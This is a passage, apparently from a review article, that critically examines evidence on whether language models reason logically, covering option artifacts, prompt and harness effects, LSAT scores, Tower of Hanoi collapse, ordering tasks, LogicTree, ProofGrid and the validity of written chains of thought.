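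Rotation doesn't remove clues in the options. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the options without the question, along with a few solved examples in the same form. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the letter that was most often correct. The largest gain was 33 points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, a commonsense test in which the model picks the best continuation of a text. People wrote the right continuations in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the models tested may have used style to tell them apart.

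The researchers tested three explanations:

- To test for memorised answers, they gave the models the question with four blank or identical options, so that only a remembered letter could help. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely.
- To test for preferences about single options, they had the models judge each option on its own. On the science and academic tests, this worked less well than seeing the options together, so the models must have been comparing them.
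- To test whether the models could guess the question, they asked them to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. This was about as accurate as choosing from the options directly. In 43 cases where LLaMA-2 wrote an answerable question and chose the right option, 42% of its questions meant the same as the original.

A model may therefore need some inference to get the answer without the question, though not the inference that the benchmark is meant to test. None of the three benchmarks tests logic, but Yu and colleagues' options-only results show that ReClor, which does, has the same weakness.

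### Instructions and worked examples

Chung and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 to answer "without performing any logical reasoning". Its score rose from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor and from 51.9% to 53.2% on LogiQA2, a revised version of LogiQA. Its score fell from 32.2% to 28.6% on their own benchmark, DivLogicEval, which joins unrelated everyday sentences with logical connectives so that common knowledge doesn't help. The researchers interpret these results as a sign that ReClor and LogiQA2 depend less on logic than DivLogicEval does.

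That conclusion is plausible, given how few ReClor questions ask what follows from a set of premises, but this experiment supports it only weakly. As the researchers acknowledge, telling a model not to reason doesn't disable any of its processes, and GPT-3.5 may have used much the same process both times. The gains were 25 of 1,000 questions on ReClor and about 19 of 1,470 on LogiQA2, which could be chance. The strict score on LogiQA2 rose more, from 15.9% to 20.7%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

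Worked examples seem a more direct way to influence how a model reasons. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) tested whether the examples need to be logical. They used Codex, an OpenAI model, on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks that were difficult for language models of the time. Before each question, they gave Codex three examples with valid reasoning, three with invalid reasoning, or no reasoning at all. One invalid example argued that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. All the invalid examples still ended in the right answer.

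Valid examples gave the highest average accuracy, but invalid ones came close and did better than examples with no reasoning. Some of the published examples the researchers started from already contained errors, including one that gave −61 × −3 as 123 instead of 183.

The Codex result counts mainly against the idea that worked examples improve scores by teaching logic, and less against the idea that Codex was reasoning. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) had reported a similar result on other tasks, and found that models wrote similar steps after seeing invalid examples as after valid ones. The examples seem to have prompted the models to work in steps without teaching them which steps to take. A student who already knows the method can likewise ignore a mistake in a worked example. The examples still had to look like an attempt at the problem, because scores were much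 lower when the wording of the steps was incoherent or unrelated to the question.

### A perfect LSAT score

Reasoning models write out steps without being asked, so we might expect prompts to affect them less. Ku (2026) tested this in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, using eight reasoning models and the April 2025 LSAT, which was released after the stated training cutoffs of all eight. The test has 77 questions, 50 on logical reasoning and 27 on reading comprehension. Ku also used 1,037 older questions that the models could have seen in training.

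One logical reasoning question presents an argument that Massachusetts was not the first government after China's to issue paper currency, because New France had paid its soldiers in playing cards five years earlier. The reader has to find the assumption the argument needs, which is that the cards were made of paper. All six larger models chose this option, and the two small ones chose others.

Ku tried three prompts. The first just asked for the answer. The second told the model to act as an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and to follow a five-step method. The third told it to reply with only a letter. In a separate run, Ku shuffled the answer options. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and each question on the new test is worth 1.3 percentage points.

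| Model | Plain question | Five-step method | Letter only | Options shuffled | Older questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 97.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 98.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100.0 | 98.7 | 96.1 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 94.8 | 93.2 |
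| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 55.8 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 49.4 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 53.2 | 59.7 | 70.1 | 64.9 | 63.2 |

With the plain question, the six larger models scored between 92% and 100% on the new test, and no change of prompt or option order changed any of their scores by more than three questions. On the older questions, which allow a more precise comparison, the prompts changed the larger models' scores by at most 0.8 points and shuffling the options changed them by at most 0.3.

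The individual answers were stable too, at least for the best models. After shuffling, three of GPT-5's answers to the 1,037 older questions went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, which gives a robust correctness of about 98.5%. QwQ-32B scored 93.2% both times, but 32 answers went from right to wrong and 32 from wrong to right, so its robust correctness was about 90%. For the small 7B model it was only 42%. These changes may not be due to the order of the options, because models also vary when they answer the same question twice. The 7B model gave the same answer five times in a row on only 35% of the older questions.

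This is good evidence that the larger models' LSAT scores do not depend on a particular prompt or on the position of the right option. It does not rule out that the models use clues in the text of the options, since Ku did not test them on the options alone.

The perfect score itself adds little evidence, because a model with a 98% chance of getting each question right would answer all 77 correctly about one time in five, and Ku ran six strong models several times each. Kimi K2 Thinking answered every question correctly when given the plain question, but missed three when told to give only the letter.

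Ku also argues that the close match between old and new scores is reasonable evidence that the models reason rather than recall. The new questions make it unlikely that the models had stored the answers, although a stated cutoff may not cover every later stage of training. But, as with the matched arithmetic problems of GSM1k, a method suited only to this type of question would work equally well on the old and new questions.

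### Turning off the thinking

Users can switch off the thinking phase, the long chain of thought before the reply, in two of the models. On the new test, this lowered GPT-5's score by 5.2 points (four questions), from 98.7% to 93.5%, and Claude Opus 4's by 7.8 points (six questions), from 98.7% to 90.9%. Chance could explain GPT-5's drop (p = 0.125) but is less likely to explain Claude Opus 4's (p = 0.031). On the older questions, the drops were smaller, at 3.4 and 2.5 points, but chance is not a plausible explanation for them.

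On the older questions, Claude lost 3.9 points in logical reasoning but only 0.2 in reading comprehension. GPT-5 lost 3.8 points in logical reasoning and 2.7 in reading comprehension, a much smaller difference.

Ku concludes that a perfect score comes from a model that reasons. The study is a preprint by a single author, and the experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion. Without the thinking phase, both models still scored above 90% on the new test and above 95% on the older questions. Thinking reduced errors considerably, but most of the right answers did not depend on it. Those answers could have come from inference inside the network, familiarity with LSAT questions or clues in the options, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

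They could also have come from reasoning in the reply. The baseline scores in this experiment match those for the plain question, which suggests that Ku used that prompt and left the models free to explain their answers. In the playing-card example, Claude goes through all five options in its thinking, then again in its reply before naming its choice. With thinking switched off, it could still have reasoned in the reply.

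The letter-only prompt, by contrast, shortens the reply but leaves the thinking phase running, so the high scores under that prompt don't show that the models can answer without writing steps. A better test would both switch off thinking and ask for only a letter.

Thinking alone is not enough for high accuracy. The two small models learnt from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought and write in the same format, but with the plain prompt they answered barely more than half of the new questions correctly. In a pilot study, Ku trained a copy of the 7B model to score chains of thought against the official explanations for 209 other LSAT questions, then used it to choose the best of five attempts at each new question. This raised accuracy from 51.9% to 63.6%, compared with 55.8% for taking the most common answer. Ku sees this as selection for more rigorous reasoning. But half the points in the training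 scores were for judging each option correctly, so the scorer may have learnt partly to recognise right answers.

Ku also describes the larger models' errors as "deterministic", meaning that they recur however often the model tries. But GPT-5 made 28 errors in its first attempts at the older questions, and taking the most common of five answers corrected 18 of them. Those 18 look more like slips than gaps in what the model can do.

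### The software around the model

A harness is the software that sends a model its input and controls what the model can keep from one step to the next. It can have a very large effect on scores in tasks with many steps. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% on the same benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. OpenAI had reported in July that similar settings tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (*How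 enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*).

The choice of harness can easily distort comparisons. TNW points out that many outlets, itself included, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement.

Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar games without instructions, so the model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The benchmark is unrelated to ARC-Challenge, and it is not a test of textual logic, where the premises are given and the model has to work out what follows from them. Deduction may help in the games once a player knows the rules, and ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down the game mechanics as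 logical rules. But the score also depends on exploring, planning and remembering what happened many moves ago, and the two harnesses handle memory differently.

An LSAT question needs only one prompt and one reply, so nothing has to carry over between requests, and we shouldn't expect a gap of 37 points. Software can still affect a logic score in simpler ways, such as by cutting off a long answer before the model has finished. A token cap did this to answers to some of the scrambled mathematics problems of Golikov and colleagues.

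## Longer chains of inference

A model that has learnt a rule needs no further knowledge to solve a longer problem, whereas a model that relies on stored examples or a template for short problems may fail on it. Lengthening problems is therefore an obvious way to look for a general procedure. The results are hard to interpret, though, because accuracy should fall with length even in a model that has learnt the rule.

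### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step of an n-step problem right with probability p, its errors are independent, and any mistake spoils the answer, then its chance of a right answer is pⁿ. A model that is 99% accurate per step gets a 100-step problem right 37% of the time, and one that is 99.9% accurate gets it right 90% of the time.

Setting pⁿ = ½ gives the length of problem the model can solve half the time. This is n = ln ½ / ln p, or 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that once step accuracy is high, a tiny improvement can greatly extend the length of task a model can finish. Fewer slips may therefore be enough for a newer model to pass a test that an older one failed, even if both apply the same rule.

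Falling accuracy alone does not show that the rule is missing. How accuracy falls as problems get longer is more informative. If a model makes errors at a constant rate per step and solves 90% of 100-step problems, it should solve about 81% of 200-step problems and 35% of 1,000-step ones. A drop from 90% to zero between 100 and 200 steps would need another explanation. This comparison is only a rough guide, because *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that models don't keep a constant step accuracy over long tasks and sometimes correct their own mistakes.

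Earlier work treated compounding errors as a more serious obstacle. Lawsen (2025) writes in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that *Faith and Fate* (2023) presented them as a fundamental limit on what larger language models can achieve. Lawsen objects that the argument assumes models can't recognise their limits and adapt, for example by writing a program instead of a long list of steps.

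Jiang and Zhai cite the house puzzles of ZebraLogic, another early case, as evidence that reasoning models' accuracy can collapse as problems grow. Part of any such drop comes from the scoring, which counts a puzzle as solved only if every cell is right. If a model filled in each cell correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, it would solve 83% of puzzles with nine cells and 48% of those with 36. Real errors are not independent, since putting the tea drinker in the wrong house usually displaces someone else too.

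### The Tower of Hanoi

The study that drew most attention to problem size came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The same procedure works for any number of disks:

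1. Move all the disks except the largest to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the other disks on top of it.

Steps 1 and 3 are smaller Tower of Hanoi puzzles, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks. For each size of puzzle, the researchers collected 25 attempts per model and checked every move with a simulator.

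All the reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell to nearly zero accuracy once the puzzles passed a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made no meaningful difference on either the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

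The result with the supplied procedure seems to support the opposite conclusion. If a model fails at the same problem size whether or not it is given the procedure, it probably fails at carrying out the moves, not at finding the procedure. This is a serious limitation, but we would expect it from a system that knows a rule and cannot apply it reliably hundreds of times.

*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. A small model, Qwen3-4B with its thinking phase switched off, had to solve a seven-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves. The benchmark's commentary marks the first 22 moves as correct. At move 23 the model put disk 5 on a peg that already held disk 3, a smaller disk. It carried on, and after move 63, the number of moves a six-disk puzzle takes, it reported that it had finished.

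### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen replied to the Apple study within days, in a comment written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. One objection was that a long list of moves might not fit within the models' output limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, but argues that they had cut their answers short on purpose. In one replication, a model described the pattern and then stopped "to avoid making this too long".

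Shojaee and colleagues answered this in a revised version of their paper, where they dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks and pointed to where the errors occurred. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks it came within about the first 100 moves of 1,023. A model that stops early to save space leaves a correct but unfinished list, so stopping early does not explain wrong moves so near the start.

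Simple compounding of errors can't be the whole explanation for the collapse. If a model made random errors at a constant rate, a first error near move 40 would suggest roughly one error in 40 moves. At that rate, it would solve a five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only 46% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks almost every time. The estimate is crude because it uses only failed attempts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that each move became harder to get right as the stack grew.

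The researchers also set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most probable next token. It still collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random sampling it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles. This shows that the failures don't come from unlucky random choices of token. It does not rule out compounding error, because the most probable token can still sometimes be wrong.

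Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was more damaging. The original study included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles from the revised paper. They maintain that the main result stands, since the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

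Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy over a small number of trials. Most of the models can evidently write the procedure as code. But the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could write from memory, so the test is weak evidence about whether the model could follow the procedure itself.

### A re-test with Gemini

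Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each setting ten times. To remove output length as a factor in the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the last one had reached. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. The short requests make each response easier to produce, but they also require the model to work out from each position how far the solution has got. When two copies of Gemini took turns, they began to struggle at four disks. Their moves were usually legal but went back and forth without bringing the puzzle closer to a solution.

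Results on River Crossing were very different when the test included only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The contrast makes sense given what the puzzles require. When the boat holds four, two pairs can cross and one pair can come back, over and over. This routine is safe for any number of pairs because nobody is ever separated from their agent. When the boat holds three, the pairs have to split up, and the solver must search for an order that keeps everybody safe. Gemini could repeat the easy routine for nearly 200 crossings, so length by itself was not the obstacle. The models in the Apple study mostly failed the 11-move puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two, but Gemini had little difficulty with it, so that early failure was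 a weakness of particular models.

*The Illusion of Thinking* still supports a narrower conclusion than its original one. The reasoning models of mid-2025 could not reliably carry out the Tower of Hanoi procedure beyond about eight disks, even with the procedure in the prompt and enough room to write the moves. The experiments don't show that the models lacked the rule or explain why the error rate per move rose with the number of disks. Newer models may fail only at much higher disk counts, or not at all.

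### Lines of up to 1,024 people

Jiang and Zhai's ordering task avoids some of these difficulties because a model only has to answer yes or no, not print hundreds of moves. They generated lines of 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 problems at each size, and gave every problem in two versions. In the original version, every premise has the form "Amy is in front of Bob". In the other, some premises take the form "Bob is behind Amy", and the premises are in a new random order.

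The table shows results for GPT-4.1, which had to answer without writing any steps. All figures are percentages.

| People in line | Original version right | Rewritten version right | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| 32 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| 128 | 94.0 | 92.5 | 87.9 |
| 256 | 89.5 | 86.0 | 81.5 |
| 512 | 82.0 | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| 1,024 | 77.5 | 68.5 | 67.3 |

Each pair of answers can be classed as R (both right), D (both wrong) or U (exactly one right). At 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 scored 77.5% on the original version, but R was only 56.8%. U was 32.7% and D was 10.5%, so mean accuracy (R + U/2) was about 73% and invariance (R + D) was 67.3%. Random guessing would give an R of 25% and a mean accuracy of 50%, so GPT-4.1's mean accuracy was only about 23 points above chance.

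Some of this instability could be ordinary randomness in the model's output. To check, the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the same original prompts twice. Across all sizes, it gave the same answer 96.4% of the time, compared with 87.9% when it was given the two versions of a problem. Most of the disagreement between versions therefore appears only when the text changes.

Accuracy falls with length no faster than random mistakes would cause. At 128 people, GPT-4.1 scored 94%, as we would expect if it solved 88% of the problems and guessed the rest. If it made mistakes at a constant rate per inference, it should solve about 35% of the problems at 1,024 people and score about 68% with guesses included. It scored 77.5%. On this evidence alone, GPT-4.1 could have internalised the rule and be making occasional mistakes in applying it.

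Yet GPT-4.1 probably didn't apply the rule a thousand times in a row, because it had to produce a one-word answer in only a few passes through its layers. The task allows the shortcut about the two ends of the line, which needs only one premise. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that length in their task measures how much text the model has to handle and doesn't isolate chains of inference. The errors at 1,024 people may come from failing to find the right sentence among 1,023.

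Results from their second task support this suspicion. The model is given if-then rules about invented words and has to say whether a conclusion follows. When it doesn't follow, one of the rules still leads to the conclusion, but the chain is broken somewhere, so the model can't answer correctly just by spotting that rule. GPT-4.1 got both versions right on 90% of problems with four rules, 55% with eight and 36% with 32. With 32 rules, all eight models were within four points of chance on the original wording. More rules meant longer proofs and more irrelevant material, so this task doesn't isolate the effect of inference length either. But the models' success on long lines did not carry over to it.

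Success on long problems can be misleading. An earlier version of the generator accidentally listed everybody's name at the top of the problem in the order in which they stood. A small model fine-tuned on these problems scored at least 99% at every length up to 2,048 people. When the researchers shuffled the names, its accuracy fell to between 62% and 66%, because it had learnt to read the answer off the list.

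### Other words for the same order

Jiang and Zhai also reworded the descriptions of the same lines of people, changing "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right". This lowered GPT-4.1's average accuracy across all lengths on the original version from 93.1% to 70.9%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, dropped from 94.1% to 80.4%, while Qwen3.5-27B improved from 81.4% to 86.2%.

Much of GPT-4.1's problem was a bias towards answering yes. It answered yes to 78% of the left-right questions, although yes was the right answer to only half of them. Tests on a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-9B, suggest how this can happen. On short lines, the researchers could read the right answer from the model's internal states even though it answered yes almost every time. A model can therefore work out the relevant information and still answer wrongly, which is a different failure from being unable to order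 people.

Qwen3.5-27B had mixed results with invented words. It scored about 87% when one person was "more zorbic than" another. When the problem was rewritten with made-up directions, "vorpward of" and "morpward of", it scored 54.6%, barely above chance, even though the prompt explained that they were opposites. The logic is the same in both cases, but "more … than" is a familiar pattern that signals an ordering whatever the adjective, so the model may depend on that pattern to identify the kind of problem.

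Training can make the skill less dependent on particular words. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers for six other relations, such as seniority and order of arrival. It then scored 100% on those relations, but its score on "in front of" rose only from 55.6% to 56.4%. In a separate run, reinforcement learning on lines of 16 to 128 people raised the same model's score on "in front of" to 81.2%, although that relation was not in the training data. The runs used different data and budgets, so they don't show which method is better in general. Once lines reached 256 people, twice the longest in training, even the model trained with reinforcement learning gave matching answers to the two versions no more often than expected by chance from its overall mix of yes and no answers.

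### More reasoning, longer lines

All the models discussed so far had to answer with little or no reasoning. Jiang and Zhai also tested GPT-5.4, a newer model, at four levels of reasoning effort. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

| Effort | 4–1,024 people, original | 4–1,024 people, rewritten | 2,048 people, original | 2,048 people, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
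| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

At high effort, GPT-5.4 was almost perfect on lines of up to 1,024 people in both versions. This is much better evidence of a general procedure than GPT-4.1's results, since accuracy barely fell as the lines grew 256-fold. At 2,048 people, its reasoning on the original version averaged about 15,000 tokens, or seven per person. That is enough to write out much of the line, so the model may have been reconstructing the order instead of using the shortcut. We can't tell from the token count alone.

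With 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort still scored 94% on the original version but only 65% on the rewritten one. It gave the same answer to both versions 67% of the time. These figures imply that it got both versions right on about 63% of the problems, both wrong on 4% and exactly one right on 33%. None of its answers was cut off by the length limit.

The problems with 2,048 people differed from the shorter ones in how the premises were rewritten as well as in length, so the drop in accuracy may not mean that the model has a breaking point between 1,024 and 2,048 people. In the shorter problems, the premises that said "behind" all came from one end of the line. At 2,048 people, each premise had an even chance of being rewritten, so the two wordings were mixed throughout. At the shorter lengths, GPT-5.4 with no reasoning scored 82.6% on rewritten problems when the changes were at one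 end and 74.9% when they were scattered. The researchers did not report the same comparison at high effort, so we can't tell how much of the drop to 65% comes from length.

The low-effort results show why we need R and D as well as invariance. With 2,048 people, low effort had the highest invariance of the four settings (82.5%). But both answers were wrong on roughly a third of the problems, so the extra agreement was mostly on errors.

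### Five problems with one logical tree

A stricter check on wording keeps the whole structure of an argument and replaces every sentence in it. *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL* (He, Rong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called LogicTree. A program combines seven standard rules of inference into a tree one to eight levels deep, then fills it with unrelated facts, so knowledge of the subjects doesn't help solve the problem. In one problem, the premises are that either an invertebrate has its anus on top of its body or coral reefs need light, and that the first is false. It follows that coral reefs need light, and further premises lead from there to olive oil and then to a claim about ribbons and titanium dioxide.

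Each tree appears in five problems with different sentences. The consistency ratio is the share of trees for which a model gets all five right. The table shows the results, in percentages, for Qwen3-235B, the best of the existing models tested. The last column, calculated from the model's accuracy, gives the consistency we would expect if success on each problem were independent of success on the other four.

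| Depth | Accuracy | All five right | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 90 | 82 |
| 2 | 83 | 65 | 39 |
| 3 | 66 | 30 | 13 |
| 4 | 71 | 50 | 18 |
| 5 | 46 | 15 | 2 |
| 6 | 32 | 0 | Below 1 |
| 7 | 25 | 5 | Below 1 |
| 8 | 7 | 0 | Below 1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini did worse. Neither model answered all five wordings correctly for any tree of depth three or more. According to He and colleagues, the near-zero consistency at depths of seven and eight is a sign that current models can't cope with complex combinations of rules.

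At those depths, however, measuring consistency adds almost nothing to measuring accuracy, because a model that gets 7% of problems right will hardly ever get five in a row. The middle depths are more informative. At depth four, Qwen3-235B got all five right for half of the trees, compared with the 18% expected if its successes were independent. Its successes clustered on particular trees, so whether it solved a problem depended a good deal on the logical structure and not just on the sentences. With only about 20 trees at each depth, the individual figures are unreliable, but the observed share was higher than expected at each of the first five depths. This is modest evidence that the model was responding to the logic.

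Deeper problems were also harder for other reasons. The deepest had seven sub-questions, and the scores suggest that a model had to answer all of them correctly. GPT-4o scored zero from depth six onwards, whereas guessing on a single true-or-false question would give about half. A model that was right on 90% of sub-questions would get all seven right only 48% of the time. Some models also lost marks by answering "Unknown", an option that the prompt offered but that was never correct. The sentences also became hard to read, with phrases such as "the notion that … is untrue is true" wrapped around long conditionals.

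Training improved a small model's performance on these problems. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning on LogicTree, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 went from 13% to 60% accuracy overall and from zero to 31% at depth eight. It got all five wordings right for 10% of the deepest trees. Its performance on other benchmarks improved only slightly. On ZebraLogic, the share of cells it filled in correctly rose from 30.9% to 33.4%, and on PrOntoQA, which uses chains of simple deductions much like LogicTree's, its score rose from 41% to 45%.

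## The reasoning that models write down

Most of the tests so far marked only the final answer, and a right answer can come from a shortcut. When a model writes out a chain of thought, researchers can also mark the steps. How much this adds depends on three properties of the chain. It is valid if each step follows from the premises and the earlier steps. It is needed if the model would have answered differently without it. It is faithful if it reports how the model reached its answer.

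### A right answer from an invalid step

Suppose the premises are that every cat is a carnivore, every snake is a carnivore, every carnivore is an animal, and Fae is a cat. Asked whether Fae is an animal, a model writes:

1. Fae is a cat and every cat is a carnivore, so Fae is a carnivore.
2. Fae is a carnivore and every snake is a carnivore, so Fae is a snake.
3. Fae is a snake, every snake is a carnivore and every carnivore is an animal, so Fae is an animal.

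The answer is right, but step 2 is invalid because the premises don't rule out carnivores that aren't snakes. If the question were whether Fae is a snake, the same mistake would produce a wrong answer.

The mistake may not have affected the answer. Step 1 and the premise about carnivores are enough to show that Fae is an animal, so researchers would have to change or delete step 2 to find out whether the model relied on it. The model may also have learned in training that cats are animals and used that fact to answer, in which case none of the steps describes how it got the answer.

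Written steps can, however, let a model go beyond what its fixed number of layers can compute in a single pass. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In an idealised setting, a transformer that can write t pieces of text can carry out any computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. The result shows what written steps make possible, but a trained model may not use them that way.

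### Marking the steps

Saparov and He designed PrOntoQA so that a program could mark the steps in a model's reasoning. The sentences are simple enough for the program to translate each one back into logic, then check whether it follows from the earlier ones and whether it helps to prove the goal. If the goal is to show that Fae is not herbivorous, the step "Fae is a mammal" may be valid but not help to prove it. They call such steps misleading.

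On five-step problems about made-up categories, 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps were valid by the rule used in the worked examples, and 5.9% were invalid. Its accuracy on these problems fell to chance when the premises were listed in the reverse of the order the proof needed. In failed proofs, the first mistake was usually a valid step that led away from the proof. InstructGPT could apply the rule but often chose the wrong place to apply it, which its answers alone would not have shown.

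Saparov and He counted a proof as correct if some path of steps led from the premises to the conclusion, even if other steps were invalid. By this standard the chain about Fae is correct, since its first step and conclusion are enough. They compared answer scores with proof scores across 48 experiments. The scores agreed fairly well when the model was allowed to skip steps or use other valid rules, and Saparov and He concluded that answer accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning.

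That conclusion is reasonable for PrOntoQA, which already included distractors to block the known shortcut. It gives less support to answer scores on a benchmark such as ReClor, whose options still contain clues. Agreement between average scores also doesn't mean that each correct answer came with a correct proof.

A stricter approach makes the proof itself the answer. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, introduce ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them or restore missing parts. Most tasks use propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", in a small formal language that a short prompt can explain. The others use equations. The symbols don't stand for anything, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. A program checks each proof, ignoring minor errors of form and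 reporting the first substantive error.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models released from late 2024 onwards. The table compares the percentage scores of three of them on a basic proof-writing task and on MATH-500, where only the final answer counts.

| Model | MATH-500 | Basic proof writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6 | 35 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0 | 94 |

On a different proof-writing task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, and no model solved the hardest tasks in the set.

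ProofGrid may separate the models so much better because it marks proofs, but there are other possible reasons. Some models had memorised parts of MATH-500, and the formal language may have been harder for some models than the logic was. Still, a model can't guess a proof of many lines the way it can guess "true" or "false", so Gemini's 94% is much better evidence of valid inference than the same score on a true-or-false test would be.

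The leading models often planned a proof well but were unreliable in carrying out the individual steps. InstructGPT had the opposite problem on PrOntoQA, where it handled individual steps well but was unreliable in planning the proof. This difference may not mean that models have changed, because PrOntoQA uses a single rule in plain English, while the other test uses a whole system of formal rules.

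Models also often wrote proofs containing an inference that they rejected when given it on its own. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability and found it even in the best models. It looks more like a failure of performance than of competence, since the model can identify the step as invalid. However, judging one inference is easier than writing a whole correct proof, so the model may have learned the rule only well enough for the easier task.

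A checked proof still doesn't record how the model found it. A reasoning model may write pages of trial and error first, but the checker verifies only the final proof.

### Steps that have nothing to do with the problem

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the content of the steps matters by training small models from scratch to find a way through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of the steps A* took to search it, and the route. A* is a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares first. Because it follows exact rules, a program could check every step the models wrote.

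The researchers also trained models on "swapped" data, where each maze came with the search record of a different maze. The route was still correct, but the steps before it were irrelevant. Each model trained on 500,000 mazes. The table shows the percentage of mazes for which each model found a working route.

| Training mazes | Steps in training | New mazes of the same kind | Cave-like mazes from another generator |
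|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on irrelevant steps did at least as well as those trained on correct ones, and sometimes far better, even though none of the searches they wrote was valid. Swapping a small share of the training records lowered accuracy below that of either unmixed set, and swapping a larger share raised it again. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistent steps matter more than correct ones.

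Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct searches of mazes with loops from 56.2% to 89.1%. But the share of its right answers that came with a valid search, the procedure it was supposed to have learnt, fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

Valmeekam and colleagues describe the link between valid steps and right answers as weak. Their model for mazes without loops fits this description less well, because 97.7% of its right answers on familiar mazes came with a valid search. On mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, about half of the right answers in a related experiment came with a valid search, and accuracy fell to 16.2%.

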